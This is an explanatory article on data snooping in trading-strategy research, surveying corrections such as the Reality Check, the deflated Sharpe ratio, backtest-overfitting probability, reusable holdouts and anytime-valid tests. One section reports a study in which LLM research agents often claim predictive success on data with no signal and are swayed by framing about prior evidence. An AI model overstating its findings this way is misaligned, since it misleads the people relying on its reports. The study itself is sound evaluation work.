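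Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated choosing the best of many worthless strategies on random returns. The score for each strategy was its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error, with the sign ignored. Researchers usually call a value above 1.96 statistically significant. The best of 10 strategies passed that mark in 40% of simulations, and the best of 100 in 99.9%. The best of 100 had an average t-statistic of 2.79 on the data used to choose it but only 0.82 on new data, about what a strategy picked at random would get. Testing on new data therefore removes the whole bias, as long as the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

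### Strategies that resemble one another

The formula assumes independent strategies, but most searches try variations on one idea. A rule that buys after a 50-day rise and one that buys after a 51-day rise will make nearly the same trades, so testing both gives luck little more than one chance. Nikolopoulos measures this with an effective number of strategies:

effective number = N² / (sum of all squared correlations)

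The sum includes the correlation between each pair of strategies twice, plus each strategy's correlation of 1 with itself. If the analyst's 100 rules consist of ten unrelated groups of ten identical rules, the sum is 1,000 and the effective number is 10. The expected best over five years then falls from 1.13 to 0.70.

In simulations with 500 worthless strategies, the effective number predicted the size of the best t-statistic well:

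| Arrangement of the 500 strategies | Effective number | Average best t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10 groups | 10 | 1.90 |
| 100 groups | 107 | 2.78 |
| All independent | 500 | 3.26 |

The effective number works less well when all the strategies are loosely related. Suppose each pair of the analyst's 100 rules has a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is about 4, which suggests an expected best of 0.46. But the rules share only half of their variance. The other half is independent for each rule, so she can still pick the luckiest of 100. The true expected best is √0.5 × 1.13, or 0.80. Nikolopoulos himself warns that the effective number does not suit every pattern of correlation. A researcher who uses it on loosely related strategies may set the threshold much too low.

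### A century of technical trading rules

In 1990, Lo and MacKinlay measured one form of data snooping. Researchers often group shares by a company characteristic, such as size, and test whether the groups have an alpha. Suppose the true alpha of every share is zero, but each estimate has a typical error of 5 percentage points, so no single share looks unusual. If the errors are independent, the average for a group of 100 shares should be within about half a point of zero. But researchers may have picked the characteristic because they noticed that such companies had done well. If this raises the group's average error to 1.5 points, its estimated alpha is three times its standard error and appears highly significant.

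A researcher who tests only a few famous trading rules still inherits the selection made by earlier investors. Sullivan, Timmermann and White point out in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999) that investors have tried thousands of rules over the years, remembered those that happened to work and forgotten the rest. They were responding to a study by Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron, who tested 26 technical rules (rules that use only past prices) on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986 and found that all 26 beat holding cash.

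Sullivan and colleagues widened the set to 7,846 rules, of types that investors had used for much of that time. The best rule over the 90 years to 1986 held the index when its price was above its average over the last five days, and bet on a fall when it was below. It earned 18.7% a year over that period but 2.8% a year over the next ten years, which is not significantly different from zero.

An investor in 1897 could not have known which rule would perform best. Sullivan and colleagues therefore simulated an investor who each day followed whichever rule had made the most money so far. This investor earned 14.9% a year on the Dow from 1897 to 1996, compared with 17.2% for the five-day rule. On S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, the same method lost 5.5% a year.

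### White's Reality Check

Halbert White's Reality Check, which he published in 2000, tests whether the best of many rules beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. It needs the return series of every rule tried, including the failures, and of the benchmark. Sullivan and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Calculate each rule's average daily lead over the benchmark, and note the largest.
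2. Create an artificial history by drawing short runs of days from the real one at random, with repeats allowed. Use the same days for every rule, so that similar rules stay similar.
3. Calculate each rule's average lead in the artificial history and subtract its lead in the real one. This makes every rule worthless on average. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 500 times.

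The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest result is at least as big as the real one. If that happens in 90 of the 500, the p-value is 0.18, which is too high to rule out luck.

The best of the 7,846 rules earned 9.4% a year on S&P 500 futures. Tested alone, it had a p-value of 0.04, which would usually count as significant, but the Reality Check raised this to 0.91. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of rules, which here gives more than 300, although a probability cannot exceed 1. It treats thousands of near-identical rules as separate attempts, whereas the Reality Check uses the data to account for their similarity.

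The five-day rule passed the Reality Check on 1897–1986, with a p-value below 0.002, but failed in the next ten years. Luck in choosing among the 7,846 rules is therefore a poor explanation for its earlier success. One possible explanation is that some prices in the index were out of date at the close, so nobody could have traded at the level that triggered the signal. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the highest return among all the rules over the full century fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. The five-day rule also made about 63 trades a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have used up its entire return. The Reality Check corrects only for the search among rules, and passing it does not show that a real pattern was tradable or would last.

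### Hansen's test for superior predictive ability

Adding bad rules can make the Reality Check less able to detect a good one. Suppose a rule trails the benchmark by 10% a year, with a standard error of 4 points. The third step raises its average lead to zero, so in a lucky artificial history it may lead by 8%. Enough such rules can make a good rule's 7% lead look ordinary, even though none of them could plausibly have produced such a lead.

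Peter Hansen's 2005 test uses the same return series but makes two changes. It divides each rule's lead by its standard error, so that very volatile rules no longer dominate the maximum. It also stops treating clearly bad rules as if they matched the benchmark. With five years of daily data, the cut-off is about two standard errors below the benchmark. The rule in the example is 2.5 standard errors below, so it keeps its average of −10%, and the same lucky history now gives it −2%, which no longer affects the result. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes this re-centring as the source of the test's greater power.

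### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Return series for failed strategies are often missing. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, needs the full return series only for the winner. For the other strategies it needs their number, N, and the variance of all the Sharpe ratios, V. It first calculates a threshold, S₀, from the formula for the expected best result:

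S₀ = √V × [(1 − c) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

It then compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, S, with this threshold:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × S²)]

T is the number of returns, and Φ converts a score into a probability. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Both affect the precision of the estimated Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually require a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95.

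Suppose the best of the analyst's 100 rules has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5. She has monthly returns, so she divides by √12 to get S = 0.433. If the 100 Sharpe ratios vary as much as those of worthless rules should, V is 1/60 and S₀ is 0.327, the monthly equivalent of 1.13. For normally distributed returns, skewness is 0 and kurtosis is 3, so the lower part of the fraction is 1.046. The score is

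(0.433 − 0.327) × √59 / 1.046 = 0.78

and Φ(0.78) is also about 0.78. The winner fails. The table shows how the verdict on the same Sharpe ratio of 1.5 depends on what she assumes.

| Assumption | Yearly threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen in advance | 0 | 0.999 |
| 100 rules in ten groups of near-copies | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 100 independent rules | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| The same, with skewness −1 and kurtosis 6 | 1.13 | 0.74 |

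A result of 0.78 means that a rule whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would have a measured ratio below 1.5 about 78% of the time, not that the tested rule has a 78% chance of being good.

This standard is stricter than it looks. A single worthless rule reaches a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years about four times in 10,000, so the best of 100 does so only about 4% of the time by the same normal approximation, and an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept the analyst's winner. The deflated Sharpe ratio rejects it because it assumes that the winner's true Sharpe ratio equals the expected best of 100 worthless rules, and then also allows for the full luck of a single rule. To reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, the winner would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.93, which the best of 100 worthless rules achieves far less than 1% of the time. This protects the analyst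 well against flukes, but she will also reject many good rules.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the method of choosing rather than the chosen strategy. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the probability that the strategy with the best score on one set of data ranks below the median of all the strategies on another. To estimate it, a researcher needs the return series of every strategy tried, over the same dates, and then follows these steps:

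1. Cut the history into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best in them.
3. Rank that strategy against all the others in the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks.

The PBO is the share of these splits in which the winner falls into the lower half of the ranking. The small example below has four strategies and four blocks, and scores each strategy by its total return in percent.

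| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −3 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's place in the other two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | C | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | B | 2nd |
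| 1 and 4 | B | 1st |
| 2 and 3 | B | 1st |

The winner finishes in the lower half in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 50%. The same value is expected when all the strategies are worthless, because past success then has no relation to later rank. Real applications use more blocks. The *pbo* function in the finance software library fynance uses 16 by default, which gives 12,870 splits. It divides the winner's rank, counted from the bottom, by one more than the number of strategies, so third place out of four becomes 2/5, or 0.4. Researchers often report the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which is negative for any rank below the median.

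The method uses every block for both choosing and testing, so it doesn't rely on a single withheld period that may be unusual. But the 12,870 splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so they are far from separate tests. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes Bailey and colleagues for not examining how strongly the test sets are correlated. Many splits also choose a strategy on later data and test it on earlier data, which no investor can do.

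The PBO also measures rank rather than profit. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) recorded 102 strategies from an AI agent's search on large US shares from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 and the PBO was only 0.01, but the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 in 2022 to 2025. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep a high rank while losing nearly all its profit. Its deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86 was a warning sign, because it was below 0.95. In another of his searches, on funds covering several types of asset, the PBO was 0.80 and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 in later years.

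### When nobody knows the number of trials

All four corrections require a record of the search. Bailey and colleagues observe that published backtests almost never state how many strategies the researchers tried. If the analyst forgets to count 90 of her 100 independent rules, her threshold drops from 1.13 to 0.70, and the same winning rule passes.

Even an honest analyst can find it hard to define how many rules she has tried. A rule she rejected after looking at a chart also counts as a trial, although no program recorded it. Other investors tried even more rules before her, and Sullivan and colleagues stress that the Reality Check corrects only for the kinds of rules included in it. Nikolopoulos adds that the number of trials is often implicit in machine learning, since a program may adjust thousands of settings within what the researcher counts as one model.

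Researchers sometimes record how many portfolios they tested but not each portfolio's returns. *VST* (2026) searched 852 portfolios and selected 20. It reports that a full deflated Sharpe ratio could not be calculated because the records contained only summary Sharpe ratios, not the return series needed for skewness and kurtosis. The portfolios were also correlated, so a threshold that assumed 852 independent trials was too high by an unknown amount.

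Counting every logged trial can make a test almost impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested its strategies on 139 days of returns, after 545 trials had been logged. The threshold came to a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, far above the result of any strategy tested. Most of the logged trials were measurements other than trading strategies, such as the accuracy of a model's forecasts. Failing such a test is little evidence that a strategy is worthless.

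### How often the corrections reject good strategies

With real data, nobody knows which strategies have a true edge. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) therefore simulated 40 strategies over a selection period of 322 days, gave five of them a true edge, and repeated each setting 400 times. One selection method always adopted the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio. The other adopted the best strategy that passed four checks, or none if no strategy passed. The checks included a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, profits spread over time, and profits that did not depend on a few good days.

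| True edge per year | Typical t-statistic of a good strategy | False adoptions without checks | Runs in which a strategy passed | False adoptions with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20.2% | 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40.3% | 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 80.6% | 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row gives the best evidence that the checks work. About 19 runs led to an adoption, and none of these adoptions was false. If the checks had been no better at telling good strategies from bad than picking the highest Sharpe ratio, the chance of seeing no false adoptions would have been about 0.5%. But the researcher would have adopted nothing in 95% of runs, even though every run included five strategies with a real edge of 20% a year.

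The first row is much weaker. Zheng compared the checks with a control that adopted the top strategy equally rarely, but at random. All of the control's adoptions were false, compared with 40% with the checks, and he treats this difference as proof that the checks work. But both figures rest on only about seven adoptions. In the long run, a random control must be wrong as often as the unchecked search, which was wrong 59% of the time, and seven cases are too few to establish a difference between 59% and 40%.

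Zheng concludes that the checks add nothing once a good strategy's t-statistic exceeds about 2.5, because the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio then nearly always has a real edge. That threshold depends on his simulation, in which one strategy in eight was good. If only one in 1,000 were good, at least one of the other 999 would often have a t-statistic above 3 by luck, and a correction would still be useful.

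He also found that the checks can become useless when applied to total returns, because market swings hide a strategy's edge. In simulations based on Chinese exchange-traded funds, the market's daily standard deviation was 2.1%, compared with 0.7% for the part of the return specific to a strategy. When he used total returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every good strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4. After he subtracted the market's return, the checks led to the adoption of a good strategy in 98% of runs at that strength. A researcher who makes this mistake may not notice it, and would probably conclude that the strategies were bad.

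Gencay's results also show how hard it is to prove a moderate edge. He repeated the AI search five times with 18 trials each, and all five winners made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None passed after correction for the number of trials, with deflated Sharpe ratios between 0.15 and 0.29. Rejecting them was not clearly a mistake, because holding all the shares in equal amounts gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years. But even a single strategy chosen in advance, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

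Combining several corrections does not guarantee a better forecast. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) presents the MinervaScore, a grade that combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the PBO, Hansen's test and a minimum length of record. According to Zheng, its developers calibrated the grade on 359,062 backtests and then tested it on real markets under a plan fixed in advance. The rank correlation between the grade and later performance was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. The grade may still help expose badly documented backtests, but this result gives investors no reason to prefer strategies with high grades.

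None of the corrections can detect leaked data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. It also did well in the later test period, because the leak was there too.

Nikolopoulos proposes a check that detects some leaks without requiring a count of trials. The researcher runs the entire process, from preparing the data to choosing the winner, on artificial returns that nobody could predict. If the winners still do well on the later part of the artificial data more often than expected by chance, something in the process is wrong. He uses five kinds of artificial market, including one with changing volatility and one in which prices bounce between the buying and selling quotes. Passing does not prove that a strategy works on real data. The check also requires that a computer can repeat the whole process,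 so it misses any choice the researcher made because she remembered how real markets had behaved.

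## Held-out periods that have already been seen

An analyst can withhold data from 2021–2025 from a program, but she still remembers those years. She knows that chip makers' shares soared from 2023, and would be reluctant to design a rule that avoided them. Even her decision to score news with a language model reflects hindsight, because few investors would have considered this in January 2021.

Bailey and colleagues list such hindsight, conscious or not, among the reasons why held-out tests of trading strategies are unreliable. Another reason is the shortage of data. They cite a recommendation against held-out tests on fewer than 1,000 observations. With monthly returns, that many observations would take 83 years, and the analyst has 25 years of data.

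### One price history for everyone

A researcher who checks the held-out returns only once can still be part of a much larger search. To illustrate this, Arnott and colleagues developed a strategy on data up to 1988 and "validated" it on data from 1989–2015. It buys shares whose ticker has S as its third letter and bets against those with U there. Its alpha was nearly 6% a year from 1963 to 2015, and it did even better in the held-out years than in the earlier ones.

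Thousands of such letter combinations are possible. Suppose 3,000 of them are worthless, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking good by luck in any given half of the history. About 150 would look good in the first half, and seven or eight of those would also look good in the second. If 3,000 researchers had each tested one combination, the seven or eight whose combinations looked good in both halves could each truthfully say they had run a single held-out test.

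Arnott and colleagues think records that nobody could search before provide better evidence, such as US company accounts from the 1920s that researchers have only recently tried to add to databases. But anyone who has read about the crash of 1929 already knows roughly how stocks performed in those years. Foreign markets provide less new evidence than one might expect from their number, because they tend to move with the US market.

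### Consulting a held-out period twenty times

Suppose the analyst has 20 ideas for picking shares, all of them worthless, though she doesn't know that. Their returns are equally volatile and unrelated to one another. She tests each idea once on the 60 months from 2021 to 2025, then uses the results in one of four ways.

| What she does with the 20 results | Expected Sharpe ratio on 2021–2025 | True Sharpe ratio |
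|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses an idea chosen in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the best idea | 0.85 | 0 |
| Combines the ideas that made money | 1.1 | 0 |
| Combines all 20, reversing those that lost money | 1.6 | 0 |

Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless idea is typically about 0.36 above or below zero. Reversing the losing ideas, by betting against the shares they pick, makes all 20 ratios positive. Combining the ideas in equal parts keeps the average return the same, but their ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The combined ratio is therefore 0.36 × 4.5, or about 1.6.

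Counting the trials does not fully correct for this. With 20 trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio of the combination is about 0.94, almost enough to pass. But the analyst used each of the 20 answers to decide whether to use an idea as it was or reversed, so she in effect picked the best of 2²⁰, or about a million, related rules.

When researchers revise a model after a poor held-out score and test it again on the same data, the held-out data have influenced the model. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, argue that changes inspired by the data tend to exaggerate how well a model fits. Holding out data can in principle discourage such changes, but only if the modeller cannot keep consulting the held-out data.

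### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a researcher can safely consult held-out data many times if a program limits what she learns each time. She may use the training data freely, but only the program, called Thresholdout, can read the held-out data. Suppose she asks how often a rule predicts the right direction:

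1. The program calculates the rule's success rate on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training rate.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also varies the threshold slightly at random. For a rule that is right 56% of the time on the training data and 55% on the held-out data, the program would normally report 56%, so the researcher learns only that the two rates are close. For a rule with rates of 60% and 51%, it might report 51.3%, which is the held-out rate plus a small random error. The random errors keep any single held-out observation from having much influence on the answers, which makes it hard to fit a rule to chance patterns in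 the data.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues tested the reuse of held-out data on pure noise. They generated 10,000 random attributes and labeled each record by coin flip, with 10,000 records for training and 10,000 held out. They then combined 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets. With ordinary reuse, the combination appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets, although no method could truly do better than 50%. Thresholdout prevented this error, and in another test, where 20 attributes really were related to the label, it still allowed the researchers to find a good predictor.

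The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer before the budget runs out is within τ of the true rate. For a small budget B and m questions, the number of held-out observations needed is proportional to

B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

Asking more questions therefore does little harm, as long as few of the rules do much worse on new data than in training. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of such rules the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out observations.

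The analyst could not rely on this guarantee. With the constants in the proof, 20 questions with β = 0.05, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a budget of one would require about 4.5 million observations. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer observations, but the analyst has only 60 months. The proof also assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, but stock returns are not and do not. Most importantly, it requires that she learn about the held-out data only through the program, but she lived through 2021–2025 and already knows some of what happened.

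### AI agents that judge their own forecasts

An AI agent can make 20 revisions in minutes, and it often decides when the result is good enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) measured how often agents claim to have found a pattern where none exists. Each agent received 700 months of artificial returns and eight possible predictors. It could make up to 40 calls in total to run code and try models, then had to decide whether its model would beat the running average in later months it could not see.

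In 110 of the samples, no predictor had any relation to returns. Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed success in 34% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave false positives in 8%.

Liu then added one sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. The table shows how often they claimed success with and without this sentence. The samples with a real predictor had a true R² of 1%, a strong signal for monthly returns. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case OpenAI had changed the models, so their rates differ slightly from those above.

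| | No predictor, original instructions | No predictor, 5% sentence | Real predictor, original instructions | Real predictor, 5% sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Conventional test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

Without the sentence, Opus and Terra detected more real predictors than the conventional test, mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false positives as each agent, none of the commercial agents clearly outperformed it, and Qwen3-32B did much worse.

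A stricter standard always detects fewer real predictors. The drop for Opus was about what one would expect, since a conventional test with a similarly low rate of false claims would detect about 39% of them. The GPT models became much stricter than the sentence required. A test with only 1% false claims would still detect about 25%, far more than Sol or Terra did.

A remark about earlier research also changed the agents' conclusions. On one set of samples, Terra claimed success 87% of the time when told of earlier evidence of a real signal and 34% of the time when told that success was very unlikely, although the data were the same. Some of Terra's models had exploited repeated returns in these samples, but the difference remained large when Liu counted those cases in the least favourable way.

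The agents never saw the later months, so reusing held-out data did not cause these errors. With real data, the agents may also know the held-out period. Liu found that Opus could recall some historical returns of common investment factors without any tools.

One remedy is to let the agent build the model but evaluate it with a fixed test on data the agent has not seen. When Liu applied the Clark–West test to the later months, it gave at most 5% false positives but detected only 25–28% of the real predictors.

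### Recording every trial

Software can record everything an agent tries, which is much harder with a human researcher. In Gencay's system, an agent can combine only approved inputs and operations, none of which uses future prices. A program checks each proposal, runs the backtest and adds the result to a ledger. The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting can then be calculated from the true number of trials instead of the researcher's estimate.

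Every strategy the language models found failed this evaluation. GPT-4.1 found the strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 in the held-out years. In a separate search, Claude Sonnet 5 made 80 valid proposals, and the Sharpe ratio of the best one fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

Gencay also certified any portfolio whose held-out Sharpe ratio had a 95% interval entirely above zero. Over 2017–2025, an S&P 500 fund and an equal mix of 39 funds both met this standard. A portfolio with random weights did not meet it despite gaining 23% over the same nine years, so a held-out profit alone proves little.

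The ledger records the agent's trials but not how often Gencay looked at the held-out years, and several of his experiments used the same ones, 2022–2025. Reusing them cannot have produced a false success here, because every discovery failed, but it could if someone kept running new searches until one passed.

Zhang (2026) addresses this problem in *Hard to Fool* by letting each strategy use its final test period only once. The system writes a permanent record before it opens the data, so a run that crashes still counts as the one attempt. One strategy from a language model traded options on a Nasdaq-100 fund. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the search period, 3.34 in a validation period, and 0.26 in the final test. A researcher who had stopped after validation might well have invested in it. However, other strategies can still use the same final months, so what Zhang learns from one test could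 influence the design of later strategies.

### Why search corrections and leak checks cannot replace each other

Gencay's deliberately leaking strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of about 35, passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio test and the test for backtest overfitting, and its Sharpe ratio reached 51.5 in the held-out years. Even in the search with 102 recorded trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold was only 1.21. The leaking strategy was far above it because it predicted returns in every part of the data rather than succeeding by luck, but it used information that no investor would have had.

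A Sharpe ratio of 35 would look suspicious, so smaller leaks are more dangerous in practice. Suppose using restated company profits raises the Sharpe ratio of one of the analyst's worthless rules to 2.0 over five years. Its deflated Sharpe ratio would be about 0.96 even if she counted 100 independent trials, so the rule would pass.

A check for leaked future information does not detect whether a strategy was selected from many attempts. GPT-4.1's best strategy would have passed such a check because it used only past prices and trading volumes, but it was the best of about 100 attempts. Researchers therefore need to check for both leaks and selection.

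Gencay's approved list does not remove every leak. His stock data have survivorship bias, which he acknowledges makes active strategies look better. The list also cannot remove what a language model learned about the test years in training.

### Checking new returns as often as one likes

An investor who follows a strategy as new returns arrive will want to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because each additional look at the 5% level raises the risk of a false positive. An anytime-valid test keeps that risk below a fixed limit however often the investor looks. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, designed one for trading strategies.

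The test works like a series of bets that the strategy will make money. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, which after t days becomes

Eₜ = (1 + λ₁Y₁)(1 + λ₂Y₂) … (1 + λₜYₜ)

Y is the strategy's return for the day after costs, scaled and limited to between −1 and 1. The stake λ, between 0 and 1, must be set before the return is known. With a stake of 0.2 and Y values of 0.5 and then −0.3, a starting wealth of 1 becomes 1.10 × 0.94, or 1.034.

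If the strategy has no edge, each bet is at best fair, so expected wealth can never exceed 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 has expected wealth of at least 20 times the chance of getting there, so that chance is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds whether the researcher looks every day or once a year, so she can accept the strategy as soon as wealth reaches 20.

If she tests several strategies, she divides the 5% among them. With equal shares for 20 versions of a rule, each must reach a wealth of 400. A revised version counts as a new strategy, so it starts again at 1 and needs its own share of the 5%.

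Benhamou and colleagues tested this on simulated strategies with no edge. In one experiment, they fixed 24 rules at the start. In the other, a program kept adding strategies that had just had a lucky run. The table shows how often at least one worthless strategy passed.

| Method | 24 fixed rules | Strategies added after lucky runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test, repeated | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Anytime-valid test, full 5% for each strategy | 0.7% | 18.4% |
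| Anytime-valid test, 5% shared among all | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The drawback is that the shared test can take years to detect a real edge. In simulations of about 11 years, the researchers gave one of the 24 rules an edge of 14.4% a year before costs. The test detected it in 70% of the simulations, typically after more than nine years. It never detected an edge of 4.8%.

*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to predictors proposed by AI agents, counting only returns that become known after each proposal. When a simple script made the proposals, deliberately leaky judging methods admitted 5 to 11 times as many substandard predictors. Replacing the script with a language model produced more good predictors but did not close this gap.

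The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the rule, its trading costs and the method of setting stakes before the first return that counts, and if the shares of the 5% never total more than 5%. The strategies may resemble one another, and she may invent new ones after seeing old results. But returns from 2021–2025 cannot count as evidence for a rule she completes in December 2026, so its wealth starts at 1 in January 2027.

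Limiting each score to between −1 and 1 can also hide the full size of a rare, very large loss. The test rejects only the claim that the strategy has never had an edge since it was registered. If an edge lasts from 2027 to 2035 and then disappears, wealth may still reach the threshold in 2036 because of the earlier gains. To test whether the strategy still works, the researcher would have to start a new test with an unused share of the 5%.

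## How published return predictors performed in later years

A forecasting rule can pass every check for leaked data and lucky selection and still earn less in later years. Investors may discover the pattern and trade on it until most of the profit is gone. The market may change, for example because trading becomes cheaper. Luck can also exaggerate the return of a working predictor in the original test.

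Suppose many researchers each study a different predictor with a true return of 0.4% a month. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and journals publish only estimates above 0.4%, which have a t-statistic above 2. The published estimates will then average about 0.56%. In later years the same predictors will earn an average of 0.4%, almost 30% less, even though every predictor was real and trading did not reduce its return.

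Publication dates help to separate these causes. Finance journals have published hundreds of predictors of which stocks will earn higher returns, such as the ratio of accounting value to price. Each study uses returns up to a known month and is published in a later one.

| Cause of a decline | When returns should fall |
|---|---|
| Luck in the original estimate | As soon as the original data end |
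| Investors learning from the study | Around publication, or earlier if they read a draft |
| A general change in the market | In the same calendar years for all predictors |

### What happened to 97 predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies up to 2013. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns, according to the original study, and selling short the fifth with the lowest. On average, the original data covered 27 years and ended almost five years before the study was published.

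| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.582% | – |
| After the original data, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from those calculated from simple averages.

Any luck in the original estimate should disappear once the original data end, so the 26% drop should include its full effect. McLean and Pontiff call this figure an upper bound on the effect of data mining because some investors probably read drafts and traded on them before publication, which would also have lowered returns. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the published study. If early readers caused part of the 26% drop, the total effect of investors learning about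 the predictor was larger than 32 points.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the standard error of the 26% figure at about 10 points, because the period between the end of the original data and publication is so short. The true figure could therefore lie anywhere between 0% and 46%. Early trading could also temporarily raise a predictor's return, because investors who buy the favoured shares push up their prices. This would hide some of the decline due to luck. Returns did not fall at all in the first year after the original data ended. This could mean that luck played a small part, that early buying hid its effect, or that one year of returns is too noisy to tell.

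To check for a general change in the market, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month. Returns still fell by about 31% before publication and 53% after it. After publication, trading volume in the stocks concerned rose by about 19% beyond the general trend. Short sellers also became more active in the stocks that the predictors rated worst. The share of stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among these stocks than among the best-rated ones in the original period, and 0.46 points higher after publication.

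This is good evidence that investors responded to the research, but they could have responded to either a real pattern or a lucky one. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists chance and changes in risk, trading costs and the sample of stocks as other possible causes of falling returns.

McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell more for predictors with higher original returns, which they read as a sign that investors targeted the most profitable ones. But in their regression, the fall after publication was close to 55% of the original return whether that return was high or low, so a predictor that starts at 1% a month would lose more than one that starts at 0.5% even if investors didn't favor it.

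### The dispute over false findings

Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Nobody knows how many predictors researchers tried but never published, so a t-statistic of 2 is weak evidence for a published one. They recommended a threshold of 3 for new predictors and applied several corrections for multiple testing to 296 published ones. The Bonferroni correction rejected 158, slightly more than half, and the mildest correction rejected 80.

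Chen and Zimmermann reply that failing a strict test does not make a predictor false. For example, a threshold of 3 rejects a genuine predictor with a t-statistic of 2.5. They use Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own statistical model to calculate that only about 9% of predictors with a t-statistic above 1.96 are false. The higher threshold would reject predictors between 1.96 and 3, but 81% of these are genuine. A threshold of 3 limits the share of false predictors to 1%, while a threshold of 2.3 would be enough to limit it to 5%.

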